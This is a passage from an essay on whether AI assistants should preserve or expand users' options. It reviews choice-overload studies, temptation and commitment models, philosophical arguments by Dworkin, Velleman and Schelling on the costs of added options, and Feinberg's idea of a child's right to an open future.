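Options are more useful as evidence of well-being than as an aim. On almost any theory, people with health, money, skills and friends have better prospects than people without them, so a sharp fall in what someone can do is usually a bad sign. A company could watch for such falls among its assistant's users, but it shouldn't also train the assistant on that measure. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the same advice about their own measure.

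An assistant could also use options to break ties. Foster describes a rule that ranks menus by their best option and uses the number of options only when the best ones are equally good. In the hospital survey, this rule best fit 12 percent of people's judgments about which plan was better, compared with 14 percent for a rule based only on the best hospital. Similarly, if two flights have the same price and times but only one is refundable, the assistant should book the refundable one. But it first has to judge that the flights are otherwise equally good for the user, so most of the decision still depends on inferring the user's goals.

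Preserving a person's options can also be a limit on what an assistant may do while it pursues some other task, as in non-obstruction. A designer can defend such a limit without claiming that adding options is good. Even an assistant that knows nothing about a person's preferences has a reason not to reduce her options, since someone who chooses well is at least as well off with all of them as with only some.

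The limit is not perfectly neutral either. An objective-list theorist might think a man better off if his assistant blocked the gambling sites he visits, and a hedonist might agree if the sites make him miserable. The designer could allow the assistant to block them when he asks. The assistant then wouldn't need a theory of what is good for him, but it would still have to decide what to do if he later asked it to unblock them while tempted to gamble.

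## When large choice sets hurt, and whom

The argument that options are theory-neutral assumes that extra options do a person no harm. Psychologists have tested this by offering some people a few options and others many, then comparing their choices and how they felt about them. The results conflict, and the reasons for the conflict matter for an assistant that might, for example, send its user forty job openings.

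### Jams, chocolates and essays

Most of this research follows from three studies in Iyengar and Lepper's *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000). In the best known, they set up a tasting table at the entrance of an upscale grocery store, sometimes with 24 jams and sometimes with 6. About 60 percent of passing shoppers stopped at the larger display and 40 percent at the smaller one. Everyone who stopped got a coupon for a dollar off a jar. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) recounts that 30 percent of the shoppers who had seen 6 jams used the coupon, compared with 3 percent of those who had seen 24. So for every 100 people who walked past, about 12 bought jam when the table had 6 kinds and about 2 when it had 24.

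In another study, people picked a chocolate from either 6 or 30. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it harder and more frustrating. They rated their chocolate 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those with 6. At the end, 12 percent of those with 30 took a box of chocolates as payment instead of money, compared with 48 percent of those with 6. In the third study, students wrote worse essays when they had more topics to choose from.

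Several things could explain why a large choice set sometimes hurts. The best few options on a long list tend to be close in quality, so they are harder to tell apart. The runner-up is also better, which gives people more to regret, and they may expect a long list to include something perfect. If the woman with the job offer gets forty openings, the top two will probably suit her about equally well. She would do fine with either, but she may find it hard to stop comparing them.

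However, Scheibehenne and colleagues note that when shops cut the number of products, sales rose in some cases but fell or stayed the same in many others. If large menus reliably put people off, we would expect sales to rise more consistently.

### Averaging fifty experiments

Scheibehenne and colleagues collected all the experiments they could find, published or not, that varied how many options people could choose from. They found 50, with 5,036 participants and 63 separate comparisons. The smaller choice sets had 7 options on average and the larger ones 34. The options included jelly beans, wines, charities, mutual funds and dating partners.

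The researchers expressed each result in standard deviations, with a positive number if the larger menu did harm. The chocolate study had an effect of 0.88, which is large. The average over all 63 comparisons was 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. With an effect of 0.02, a person picked at random from the smaller-menu group would be more satisfied than one picked at random from the larger-menu group 50.6 percent of the time.

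Even with an average effect near zero, larger menus could help in some experiments and hurt in others. The results varied more than chance alone would explain, and the researchers estimated that the true effect had a standard deviation of about 0.35 between experiments. Much of that variation came from a few extreme results in both directions.

The original findings also proved hard to replicate. Scheibehenne repeated the jam study with 504 shoppers at an upscale supermarket in Germany and got an effect of 0.02. Repeats of the chocolate and jelly bean studies also found no harm from larger choice sets. The procedures differed slightly from the originals, but an effect that disappears with such small changes would be little use to a designer.

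Published experiments showed more harm than unpublished ones, and older experiments more than newer ones. You would expect this if journals had printed a surprising result sooner than failures to find it. The effect didn't depend on whether the choice was real or hypothetical, whether the experiment took place in the United States, or how many options the larger menu had.

However, people who already knew the products well, or knew what they wanted, did better with larger menus. Experimenters usually try to exclude such people or give everyone unfamiliar products, which is one reason Iyengar and Lepper used exotic jams. Experiments on choice overload therefore mostly test people who are new to what they are choosing. That may describe the woman if she is looking at jobs abroad for the first time, but not if she has worked in the same field for twenty years.

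### Which experiments to count

Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2010) replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Commentary on Scheibehenne, Greifeneder, and Todd Choice Overload*, that the average was uninformative. Many things contribute to choice overload, so a search for one overall effect mixes situations where overload occurs with situations where it doesn't. They thought researchers should ask when it occurs, since earlier experiments had already shown that it sometimes does.

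Some of the disputed experiments were Chernev's own and included participants with clear preferences. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2011) explained in *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload* that they had originally left these participants out, but added them because the journal's reviewers, including one of the three critics, asked them to.

They then recalculated the average without people who had clear preferences, expertise or a time limit, and got 0.04. When they also removed all their own experiments, the average rose to 0.14, and the confidence interval still included zero. They took this as no evidence of overload. But an interval centered on 0.14 that includes zero also includes 0.28, so the 37 remaining comparisons don't rule out a modest harm.

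Their other replies are more convincing. Chernev and his coauthors had suggested that experiments should count only if they were designed to find overload. Nobody can be sure what an experimenter intended, and this rule would make it easy to drop inconvenient results. Participants had no strong preferences in 58 of the 63 comparisons, so unfamiliarity can't be enough to cause overload. And if supporters of choice overload can blame some missing condition whenever an experiment fails to find it, no experiment could count against it.

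### Four conditions that matter

In a later analysis with 99 observations and 7,202 participants, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, tried to identify those conditions. They found four:

- *Complexity of the set*: overload is more likely if the options are hard to compare or none of them clearly stands out.
- *Difficulty of the task*: it is more likely if, for example, people have little time.
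- *Uncertainty about preferences*: it is more likely if people don't know what they want.
- *The goal of choosing*: it is more likely if people want to get the decision over with as little effort as possible.

With these conditions taken into account, menu size had a significant overall effect. The effect was similar whether researchers measured satisfaction, regret, putting off the choice or wanting to switch to another option.

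Individual experiments show how much these conditions can matter. The table lists five pairs from the 2010 collection. A positive number again means the larger menu did harm.

| Choice | Easier condition | Effect | Harder condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 16 chocolates | Had an ideal in mind | −0.36 | Had no ideal in mind | 0.72 |
| 6 or 30 pencils | One feature described | −0.12 | Six features described | 0.81 |
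| 6 or 30 MP3 players | Four features described | −0.28 | Nine features described | 0.54 |
| 6 or 30 chocolates | No time pressure | 0.08 | Time pressure | 1.21 |
| 10 or 50 jelly bean flavors | Decided whether to buy, then picked | −0.67 | Picked, then decided whether to buy | 0.22 |

Each figure in the table comes from at most 80 people, and each of the two time-pressure figures comes from 21. Experiments this small often exaggerate an effect, especially if researchers are more likely to publish striking results, so the direction of the differences is more trustworthy than their size.

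### How both analyses can be right

An average effect depends on the mix of situations researchers tested. If half the experiments used rushed newcomers and half used relaxed experts, the harm to the newcomers could cancel the benefit to the experts, leaving an average near zero even though the number of options affected almost everyone.

Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, looked for evidence of this kind of cancellation. They started from the idea that satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a point and then falls. A typical experiment can't reveal such a curve because it tests only two menu sizes, but many experiments with different pairs of sizes might.

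Suppose that newcomers are most satisfied with 10 options and experts with 20, and that satisfaction falls by one point for each option above or below that number. Increasing a menu from 2 options to 8 would then raise satisfaction by 6 points for both groups, and increasing it from 30 to 36 would lower satisfaction by 6 points for both. But increasing it from 12 to 18 would lower newcomers' satisfaction by 6 points and raise experts' by 6. Experimental results should therefore differ most for medium-sized menus.

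Zhang and Xu proved that the other explanations they considered would not produce this pattern. If more options were always better for some people and always worse for others, disagreement would not peak at intermediate numbers of options. If everyone had the same best number and differed only in how strongly they reacted, results would disagree least around that number. In the published experiments, Zhang and Xu found the most disagreement at intermediate numbers, and they concluded that choice overload is real and that the best number of options shifts considerably with the circumstances.

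This would explain why Scheibehenne and colleagues found no sign of a curve when they tried to fit a single one to all their data, since combining many curves with different peaks would hide their shape. But the evidence is indirect, because it comes from comparing experiments that differed in product, country and measure as well as menu size. An assistant also can't use it to find where the peak is for its user.

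### A test with automated recommendations

The experiment closest to an assistant's situation took place on Alibaba, the Chinese shopping platform. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* describes how Xiaoyang Long and colleagues, including four Alibaba employees, varied an automatic message over two months in 2020. The message went to shoppers who had asked a seller about a product but hadn't bought anything within five minutes. It showed that product first, followed by zero to three similar ones that an algorithm picked.

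More than 1.6 million people saw one of these messages. Shoppers were most likely to click and to buy when the message showed two products, and less likely when it showed three or four. About two-thirds of the drop in purchases came from people who didn't start looking again. The drop was larger for expensive products and on workdays. It was also larger for electronics, beauty products and food than for clothes.

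This is much stronger evidence than a tasting table, because the sample was enormous and the shoppers were spending their own money. The best number of options here was well below the six or so that Heitzig and Potham calculated for a person who makes mistakes at a certain rate. However, Alibaba's shoppers were reading an unrequested message about something they had decided not to buy, at least for the moment. Someone who has asked an assistant to find her a job will probably read past the second item.

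The experiment also measured outcomes that matter to a seller. A shopper who ignores three recommended phone cases hasn't necessarily lost anything, and one who buys a case may regret it. To learn whether fewer recommendations are better for users, researchers would have to ask them later how they felt about what they chose, or about not choosing.

### When more options help

Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025), in *Let Me Think About It*, measured both choices and feelings. In their online experiment, 2,248 people in the UK each decided twice how to split £1.25 between charity and themselves. They first picked a cause, such as animal welfare, and then saw a list of either 5 or 40 local charities working on it. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that people would give less when the list was longer.

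People gave about an extra 5 percent of the money when they saw 40 charities. They gave about 16 percent more when they could split their donation among several charities rather than choose only one. Among people who could choose only one, those who saw the long list both times were more satisfied with their decision than those who saw the short list both times (3.75 against 3.60 on a five-point scale). They also found the decision harder (2.94 against 2.61) and regretted it slightly more.

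The long list therefore made people both more satisfied and more regretful. An assistant's designers would reach opposite conclusions about whether to give users long lists, depending on whether they tracked only satisfaction or only regret.

The result for donations is also less clear than the average suggests. Among people who could choose only one charity, those who saw 5 charities in the first round and 40 in the second gave a share of the money about 9 percentage points higher in the second round than those who saw 5 both times. But those who saw 40 both times didn't give significantly more than that group. Some of the increase may therefore come from the contrast with the shorter first list.

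Yeganloo and colleagues also made the long list easier to use by having people pick a cause first, so everyone saw 40 charities of a kind they cared about. They compare their result with an experiment by Hilmy and colleagues (2023) on a donation platform in Indonesia, where people saw individual recipients with photographs and detailed stories. Donations were highest with 3 recipients, lower with 8 and lower still with 10. Reading 10 people's stories takes far more effort than skimming 40 names, and turning down nine of those people may be painful.

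Yeganloo and colleagues call their result *choice deprivation*, meaning that people had fewer options than they wanted. They arrived at this explanation only after seeing the data. They also cite Reutskaja and colleagues (2022), who surveyed consumers in six countries and found that too little choice can lower satisfaction more than too much does. But survey respondents aren't randomly assigned to good and bad shops, and someone who dislikes what they bought may decide afterwards that there wasn't enough choice. Still, a designer who has heard only about the jam study could easily hide options that users want.

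### People who look for the best

Two people in the same circumstances may respond differently to a list of forty jobs. Schwartz and colleagues (2002) distinguished *maximizers*, who search for the best option, from *satisficers*, who stop at one that is good enough. Suppose a satisficer wants a certain salary, a short commute and no night shifts. If the sixth job meets all three conditions, she stops reading, and the other thirty-four make no difference to her. A maximizer has to read all forty to know which is best, and may then wonder about jobs that weren't on the list.

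Schwartz and colleagues wrote a questionnaire to measure the tendency to maximize, which means looking for the best option instead of settling for one that is good enough. People who scored as maximizers tended to be less happy, less satisfied with their lives and more prone to regret.

*Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, 2006) then followed students looking for jobs in their last year of college. It reported that maximizers found jobs with starting salaries about 20 percent higher than satisficers', but were less satisfied with those jobs and felt more anxious, stressed and overwhelmed during the search. Whether they did better overall depends on how much the extra money was worth to them, how long the bad feelings lasted and which theory of well-being is right.

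The study doesn't show that maximizers would feel better if they saw fewer jobs, because it didn't vary how many jobs the students could find. Scheibehenne and colleagues looked at experiments that measured maximizing and also varied the size of the menu. None of them established that larger menus were harder on maximizers than on other people. Perhaps maximizers are less satisfied whatever the size of the menu, or perhaps the questionnaire is too crude to detect a difference.

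### What the questionnaire measures

The original questionnaire mixes at least three things. Some questions are about high standards, such as never settling for second best. Others are about endless comparison, such as checking other radio stations even when you like what is playing, or about difficulty deciding, such as struggling to pick a gift for a friend. A person can score high on standards and low on difficulty deciding, or the reverse. For example, a surgeon might insist on the best equipment but order it in five minutes.

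Only some parts of maximizing may account for its link with unhappiness. In *Are Maximizers Really Unhappy?*, Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008) wrote a new questionnaire that focused on wanting the best. Scores on it had little connection with life satisfaction. This suggests that high standards are mostly harmless and that the link comes from comparing options or from indecision.

Cheek and Schwartz (2016), in *On the Meaning and Measurement of Maximization*, argued that a maximizer is someone who wants the best and searches through many alternatives to find it. They treated difficulty deciding as a possible result of maximizing rather than part of it. Indecisive people tend to be less happy anyway, so scores on a maximizing questionnaire that includes indecision will correlate with unhappiness even if high standards and thorough searching do no harm.

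Shorter versions have problems too. Yeganloo and colleagues gave their donors a six-question version and got a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely people's answers to the different questions agree, of 0.52. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. Most donors also scored near the middle of the scale, so it would be a mistake for an assistant to sort its users into two types based on six answers.

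Better questionnaires would still not show whether maximizing makes people unhappy or unhappy people keep searching because nothing they have seems good enough. A third factor could also affect both. For example, students with demanding parents might look for better-paid jobs and also worry more about them, and students in well-paid fields might face a more competitive and stressful search whatever their temperament. To find out whether searching less would make a maximizer happier, researchers would have to get some maximizers to search less and compare them with others who searched as usual.

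### What an assistant can change

An assistant can't easily change its user's temperament, but it can affect all four of the conditions that Chernev and colleagues identified. It can reduce the *complexity* of forty job openings by showing only the salary, city and type of work for each at first. It can also sort them into groups. Scheibehenne and colleagues describe an experiment by Mogilner, Rudnick and Iyengar (2008) in which people were less satisfied with a larger selection only if it wasn't divided into categories.

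The assistant can make the *task* easier by giving her more time. If she has to answer the employer by Friday, asking for another week before sending the forty openings would be better than sending them on Thursday night. The assistant can also do the tedious part of comparing the openings, such as working out what each salary is worth after tax and rent.

The assistant can reduce her *uncertainty* by asking what her ideal job would look like before she sees any openings. In the chocolate experiment in the table, people who had an ideal in mind did slightly better with the larger selection, while the others did much worse. But asking about her ideal means asking what she wants, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary. She may also make up an answer because the assistant asked for one, and then dismiss a job she would have liked.

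Finally, the assistant can find out her *goal*. If she only wants to see what is out there, a long list may be interesting and do no harm. If she wants to decide this week, the assistant could first ask whether she is willing to leave her present job at all. The jelly bean experiment suggests that people cope better with a large selection when they decide whether they want anything before deciding which one. For a maximizer, the assistant could also suggest a stopping rule, such as reading ten openings and choosing among those.

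All of this extrapolates from studies of how people choose pencils, chocolates and MP3 players. Choosing a bad pencil does almost no harm, so people may give up as soon as the choice takes effort. They will work much harder to choose a job, which could protect them from overload or make it worse.

### Shown and reachable

These remedies change which jobs she sees and in what order, but she can still apply for all of them. The best-known evidence for choice overload is also mostly about what people see. In the jam study, shoppers from both displays had to go to the same shelf to buy a jar, and that shelf held the full range. On Alibaba, shoppers could still buy every product that the message left out. Neither experiment made anything unavailable, so neither is evidence that people are better off when they can reach fewer outcomes.

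An assistant can therefore expand what its user can bring about without listing every option at once. It could find forty openings, show her four and tell her that she can ask for the other thirty-six. Under the original definition, she is as empowered as if she had seen the whole list, as long as she can get the rest by asking. An assistant that measured empowerment by what she actually does might score the short list higher if the long one would have made her give up.

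The separation isn't perfect. Once she knows about the other thirty-six, she may worry that the best job is among them, or later blame herself for not looking. If the assistant picks the four badly, she may never ask for the job that would have suited her best.

The right number of openings to show also depends on what she already knows. Four might be plenty if she has never thought about working abroad, but if she knows exactly what she wants, she may do better with all forty and a way to search them.

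## Temptation, pressure, blame and bargaining losses from added options

A list of forty jobs can overwhelm someone, but even one extra option can harm a person who fully understands it and is free to ignore it. The option may tempt her or make her responsible for turning it down. Other people may expect her to take it, or threaten her because they know she can take it.

### The cost of resisting

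In Kreps's model, adding an item never makes a menu worse. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, changed the model to allow for temptation. They describe someone who will choose between a vegetarian dish and a hamburger at lunch. In the morning she prefers the vegetarian dish, but she knows she will crave the hamburger by noon. She may therefore go to a vegetarian restaurant, even though she could order the same dish at a restaurant that served both.

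Their model gives each item two values. One, u, is how good she thinks the item is when she considers it in advance. The other, v, is how strongly it tempts her at the time. A menu M is worth

U(M) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y are items on the menu. She picks the item with the highest sum of u and v. If that is also the most tempting item, its v cancels out and the menu is worth that item's u. If she picks something less tempting, she pays a cost of self-control, which is the difference between the two temptations.

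Suppose a salad has a considered value of 5 and no temptation, and a cake has a considered value of 2.

| Menu | Temptation of the cake | What she eats | Calculation | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | none on the menu | Salad | 5 − 0 | 5 |
| Salad and cake | 2 | Salad | 5 − 2 | 3 |
| Salad and cake | 4 | Cake | 6 − 4 | 2 |

If the cake is mildly tempting, she eats the same salad as before but loses 2 points by resisting. If it is very tempting, she gives in. Either way, her empowerment rises from 0 bits to 1 bit.

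An assistant that watched her eat would misread both situations. If she always resists the cake, it appears to make no difference to her. If she gives in, a goal-inference assistant would conclude that she wants cake. Her lunch order reveals only the sum of u and v, so her choice of restaurant in the morning is better evidence of what she wants to have available.

The formula counts only the most tempting item, so a second, less tempting dessert would do no further harm. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptation might build up as a menu gets longer, but they rule this out to keep the model simple. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue that the axiom responsible, which places the value of two menus combined between their separate values, excludes plausible kinds of temptation. If temptation builds up, a person might cope with either dessert alone but not with both.

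### Locking up one's own money

Many people accept a smaller set of options, though someone who never felt tempted would have no reason to, even for free. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a bank in the Philippines to design a savings account that restricted customers' access to their own money. They offered it to 710 randomly chosen clients, and 202 of them (28.4 percent) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients who got the offer, including those who turned it down, than in the control group.

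In a later experiment in the Philippines, the economist Anett John studied 913 people with low incomes, some of whom could commit to paying regular installments into a savings account. Those who signed up chose their own savings plan and their own penalty for breaking it. Average bank savings rose substantially, but 55 percent of these clients defaulted and lost money. John suggests that they had set penalties too low to overcome their self-control problems. According to *When Commitment Fails*, Innovations for Poverty Action's summary of the experiment, 27 percent of people accepted this account, compared with 42 percent for an account that only restricted withdrawals.

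These results suggest that people often know they need a limit but misjudge how strong it should be. The type of limit may also matter, because a person who locks up her savings and then saves little loses very little, while a person who promises installments and misses them pays a fine. An assistant asked to help someone save should probably favor a locked account over a plan that fines missed deposits.

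The assistant can also create the temptation. If it can order a cake in two seconds, it removes the walk to the shop, which may have been all that kept a user from buying one. She can ask the assistant to put the delay back. It shouldn't impose one without being asked, because it can't easily tell someone who is giving in to a craving from someone who simply likes cake.

### Being answerable for a choice

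Gerald Dworkin pointed out another drawback of added options in *Is more choice better than less?* (1988). People usually aren't responsible for what happens by chance, but when someone gains the power to change a thing, leaving it alone becomes her decision too, and others can blame her for it. Annegarn's *Parental Responsibility, Autonomy and Genetic Enhancement* applies this to parents who could one day choose to enhance their children's genes. Even parents who don't want enhancement would then have to decide against it.

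Having a child with Down syndrome used to be something that happened to parents, but prenatal tests and legal abortion have made it partly a choice, and one that many people find terrifying. In the course notes *Dworkin on Choice*, Green reports a student's further worry that if people can hold parents responsible for having the child, society may feel less responsible for helping them.

Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009), in *Tragic Choices*, studied an extreme case of this burden by analyzing 19 interviews with parents whose newborns had died after life support was withdrawn or limited. The parents had made the decision in the nine American cases, and doctors had made it in the ten French cases. American parents often spoke of guilt, and one mother said she felt she had "played a part in an execution". None of the French parents expressed guilt, and most seemed less distressed.

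The hospitals also differed in other ways. The American parents dealt with more changes of medical staff, for example. So the researchers asked 177 students at Cornell University to imagine being the parents of Julie, a premature baby on a ventilator. Some had to decide whether to withdraw treatment. Others read that the doctors had decided to withdraw it.

Students who chose to withdraw treatment scored 7.35 on a nine-point scale of negative feelings, compared with 6.61 for those whose doctors explained both courses and then withdrew treatment. The students who chose felt worse even though they were more confident that the decision was right. They hated having to decide, rating it 1.60 out of 9, yet they had little wish for the doctors to decide instead (2.74). Students whose doctors had decided were more interested in making the decision themselves (4.76).

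Concealing the alternative did not help. When doctors withdrew treatment without saying it could continue, students scored 7.53, about the same as those who had to choose.

In another experiment, some students read that the doctors thought there was "nothing else to be done". The table gives the students' negative feelings in cases where treatment ended.

| Who decided | Without that statement | With that statement |
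|---|---|---|
| The student | 7.42 | 6.81 |
| The doctors | 6.40 | 6.89 |

Botti and colleagues conclude that the statement relieved students who chose, because they felt less like the cause of the death. But this doesn't explain why the students who didn't choose felt worse, which did almost as much to close the gap. The students were also only imagining a baby, so their ratings are weak evidence of the size of the effect in real parents.

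An assistant can't relieve this burden just by asking the person whether she wants to decide. Botti and colleagues note that handing a decision to a doctor is itself a decision, and a parent might feel guilty about that too. She could settle who decides before a crisis, as many people do when they name someone to make medical decisions for them. During a crisis, the assistant could tell her which course it thinks is best. Telling her she has no alternative when she does would be a lie, and taking the decision from her without asking would deprive her of a choice most of the students wanted to keep.

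### Losing the default

An offer can also take away the chance to have something without choosing it. In *Against the Right to Die* (1992, later revised), David Velleman gives the example of a dinner invitation. Once you are invited, you can no longer be absent from the dinner without refusing. You might sensibly accept and still wish that nobody had invited you. The larger set of options lacks something that the smaller one had, as it did for the woman who could no longer stay contentedly near her parents once she had heard of the post abroad.

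Velleman uses this to argue against a legal right to euthanasia. He sets aside the risk of mistaken choices by assuming that patients always judge correctly whether to die. Suppose a dependent patient thinks her life is worth living. People treat her being alive as a given until someone offers her euthanasia, after which they can see staying alive as her choice and expect her to justify it. Her family may be exhausted and short of money, and Velleman thinks our culture has little respect for a life of dependence. Even if they say nothing, she may reasonably assume that her family find her choice to live hard to understand.

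The best outcome for her was to live without having to give reasons. The offer removes that outcome, so she must either live while seeming unreasonable to the people she loves or die. If their respect is most of what makes her life worthwhile, she may judge that dying is now better. That choice would be correct, but she would still be worse off than if she had never received the offer.

Velleman considers several replies:

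- *Everyone already has the option of suicide.* Existentialists say that we choose to go on living every day. Velleman answers that people don't ordinarily see one another that way, and that the harm comes from how they see the patient.
- *Patients can already refuse life-saving treatment.* This exposes them to similar pressure. Velleman accepts the harm in that case, because treating people against their will is assault.
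- *Withholding the option is paternalistic.* Velleman says it isn't, because he doesn't doubt that patients would choose well. The person making the offer does the harm.

Velleman's answer about refusing treatment shows how much his argument depends on whether people have a moral right to end their lives. He says that if he believed they had this right, he would not consider arguments of this kind against protecting it. Someone who does believe in it can therefore accept everything he says about pressure and still support legal euthanasia. *'Alive by default'* (2019), an article on his argument, describes the burden as having to justify oneself to one's peers to seem reasonable. The size of that burden depends on the peers, and Velleman offers no data on how many patients feel it.

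Similar pressure can arise over small things when technology makes them easy. *Accounting for the Moral Significance of Technology*, a paper on choosing a baby's sex, suggests that a cheap and simple home method would lead parents who had never considered choosing to ask "why not?". Assistants could have this effect on many ordinary requests. Suppose a colleague asks a woman for a report over the weekend. She could once refuse by saying there wasn't time, but if everyone knows her assistant could draft it in ten minutes, she has to say she doesn't want to.

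She can't easily get her excuse back by switching the feature off, because her colleague could ask why. Her employer could help by banning weekend requests for everyone. Velleman similarly argues that people have a reason to duel where refusing brings disgrace, and that they lose this reason if nobody can duel.

Her assistant could at least avoid advertising to her colleagues what it can do. It could also hold back some offers to her, since Velleman points out that asking people whether they want an offer often burdens them as much as making it. But he would let doctors withhold euthanasia even from patients who ask for it. An assistant that ignored her requests like this would be deciding for her, but it can avoid raising a subject and still leave her free to raise it.

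### When being unable to comply is an advantage

People often gain from being unable to do what someone else wants. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The seller knows this and holds out for a high price. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would cost him $22,000, so he would walk away. The seller's best response is to accept $16,000, so the buyer has gained by making every higher price worse for himself.

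The same reasoning applies to threats. In an example Velleman takes from Dworkin, a shop's night cashier is safer if he can't open the safe. If he could, he would be right to open it at gunpoint, and that is why robbers would choose his shop. Schelling mentions time locks on bank vaults, and trucks with signs saying that the driver can't control the alarm or locks. In *The Art of Commitment*, he adds that threats don't work on someone who can't hear them, understand them or control himself.

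An assistant that can pay or disclose anything immediately is a danger to its user. If it can send all her savings on a spoken command, a thief can take them by threatening her. If payments above $500 take effect only after 24 hours, a thief who knows this has much less to gain from threatening her. But if she can remove the delay herself, he will make her do it, so she must be unable to remove it for a while, and he must know that.

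Disclosure works in much the same way. Suppose the employer offering the post abroad asks the woman's assistant for her current salary. If assistants normally answer such questions, the employer may take a refusal to mean her salary is low. If the employer knows that assistants never answer, it learns nothing about her from a refusal.

The assistant can also bargain for her. Schelling notes that an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time is in a strong position, provided the other side knows about them. She could authorize her assistant to accept only a salary of $60,000 or more, then make herself unreachable until after the deadline. If the employer would have paid up to $65,000, it has a reason to meet her figure. But if it can pay only $58,000, she loses a job she might have taken. And if the employer's assistant has equally rigid instructions to offer no more than $55,000,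 the two can't agree even if both sides would have been happy with $57,000.

Limits of this kind can hurt her even when nobody is threatening her, for example if she needs to pay a hospital tonight. She could name a friend who can approve urgent payments, but a thief might then threaten the friend. Schelling sees the same weakness in the house buyer's bet, since the seller could pay the third person to cancel it.

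A company that provides assistants could delay every user's payments unless the user arranges otherwise in advance. Thieves would then expect the delay without checking each person's settings. An assistant that improvises a refusal during a robbery is much more dangerous, because the thief may believe the user is refusing.

An empowerment measure would count the payment delay as a loss if it were calculated as though other people's behavior did not depend on her options. A measure with a good model of thieves and a long enough horizon could include the protection that the delay gives her later options. It would still leave out the effort of resisting a cake or a parent's guilt, because neither necessarily changes what the person can bring about.

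### Limits a person sets, and limits set for her

Paternalism means interfering with a person's freedom for her own good. In *Paternalism*, Dworkin argues that John Stuart Mill's appeal to people's welfare supports only a presumption against such interference, since people don't always judge their own interests best. Mill also valued free choice in itself, but Dworkin argues that even this allows some paternalism, such as refusing to enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery.

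If a woman asks her assistant to delay her payments, it isn't being paternalistic by doing so. But an assistant is open to the charge of paternalism if it keeps a limit the user wants lifted, for example by refusing to unblock gambling sites for a man who earlier asked it to block them.

Economists disagree about how to judge such a case. Strotz, in 1955, and economists who built on his work treat the man who set the block and the man who wants it lifted almost as two people with different preferences, so removing an option is a clear improvement only if both are better off. Gul and Pesendorfer treat him as one person with consistent preferences who is better off without a temptation he would rather not face, so their model supports keeping the block. But they assume that his earlier, calmer judgment is the one that counts, and he may have set the block in a moment of excessive guilt.

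One compromise is for him and the assistant to agree, when he sets the block, that any request to lift it takes effect after two days. The craving may have passed by then, and if he still wants the sites back, he gets them. Two days could be too short for some people and longer than others need. John's savers chose their own penalties and often got them wrong, so the assistant should let him change the length of the delay, with any change also taking effect after two days.

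## Keeping a person's future open, from children to adult users

The man who blocked the gambling sites protected himself from choices he expected to make later. Young children can't do this, so other people have to protect the choices they will have as adults. In 1980, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to this protection, which he called the right to an open future.

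### Rights held in trust

Some rights, such as the right to choose one's religion, belong only to people who can make such choices. Feinberg thought that children have these rights *in trust*: others must save them for the child until she is old enough to use them. Others can violate these rights before then. A two-month-old baby can't walk, but anyone who cut off her legs would already be violating her right to walk down the street as an adult.

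Feinberg's main test case was *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1972. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, but some Amish parents refused to send theirs after the eighth grade, at 13 or 14. The Court sided with the parents. Chief Justice Burger argued that if the state required two more years of school, it would largely determine the children's religious future. As Murdoch (2014) explains in *Re-defining an Open Future*, Feinberg objected that the state's aim would be to let the children determine their own future.

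Justice Douglas wanted the Court to hear from the children, and warned that without more schooling they could never become pianists or astronauts. *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) reports that Feinberg nevertheless accepted the ruling, agreeing with Justice White that missing two years of school made little difference to the children and might be crucial to the survival of the Amish community. Bandman objects that few people who leave school at 14 may ever go back. If so, missing those two years rules out most of the careers Douglas had in mind.

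Bandman also describes the case of Martin, a 14-year-old who needed surgery for a cleft palate and harelip. His father, who believed in mental healing, refused the operation, and Martin agreed with him. Respecting Martin's choice at 14 could reduce his choices at 25. How much it would reduce them depends on whether the operation would work as well later and on what he would miss in the meantime.

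### As open as possible, or open enough

Feinberg sometimes wrote that children should grow up with as many opportunities as possible, and sometimes only that certain key options should stay open. Millum (2014), in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, argues that Feinberg's reasoning supports only the first, more demanding claim. If every adult right has a counterpart that children hold in trust, the argument gives no basis for deciding which options parents may close off.

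The demanding version would oddly require giving every child the means to exercise adult rights such as publishing newspapers and broadcasting opinions, which nobody could do. Even a rule against closing options would be too strict. In one of Millum's examples, a church admits only people who were baptized as infants, and a father declines its offer to baptize his daughter. In another, a mother takes a job in a city where her son's new school has no music lessons. The father closes an option for good and the mother makes one much harder to reach, but neither seems to violate a child's rights.

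In *A Child's Right to a Decent Future?*, Sparrow (2012) argues that a parent who wanted a child with the most options would have a reason to select a female embryo, because girls can become pregnant when they grow up and boys can't. Sparrow thinks children should instead have a reasonable range of worthwhile lives to choose from, which is close to Raz's adequate range. On this view, parents can try to close off dangerous or meaningless projects.

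Deciding which options count requires a view about which lives are worthwhile. Some bioethicists turned to the idea of keeping a child's future open to avoid taking such a view. They worried that parents who value knowledge might select a child suited to science, who might then care more about friendship. But these bioethicists still have to decide which options count, as do the designers of empowering assistants.

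### Can parents keep a future open?

In *The child's right to an open future?* (2003), Claudia Mills questioned whether keeping a child's future open is possible or even desirable. One difficulty is that some skills take an early start and a great deal of time, so a child loses some possible futures whether she specializes or tries many things. A girl who practices the violin for three hours a day has about 1,100 fewer hours a year for everything else. If her parents have her try ten activities instead, it may be too late by 18 for her to excel at the most demanding ones.

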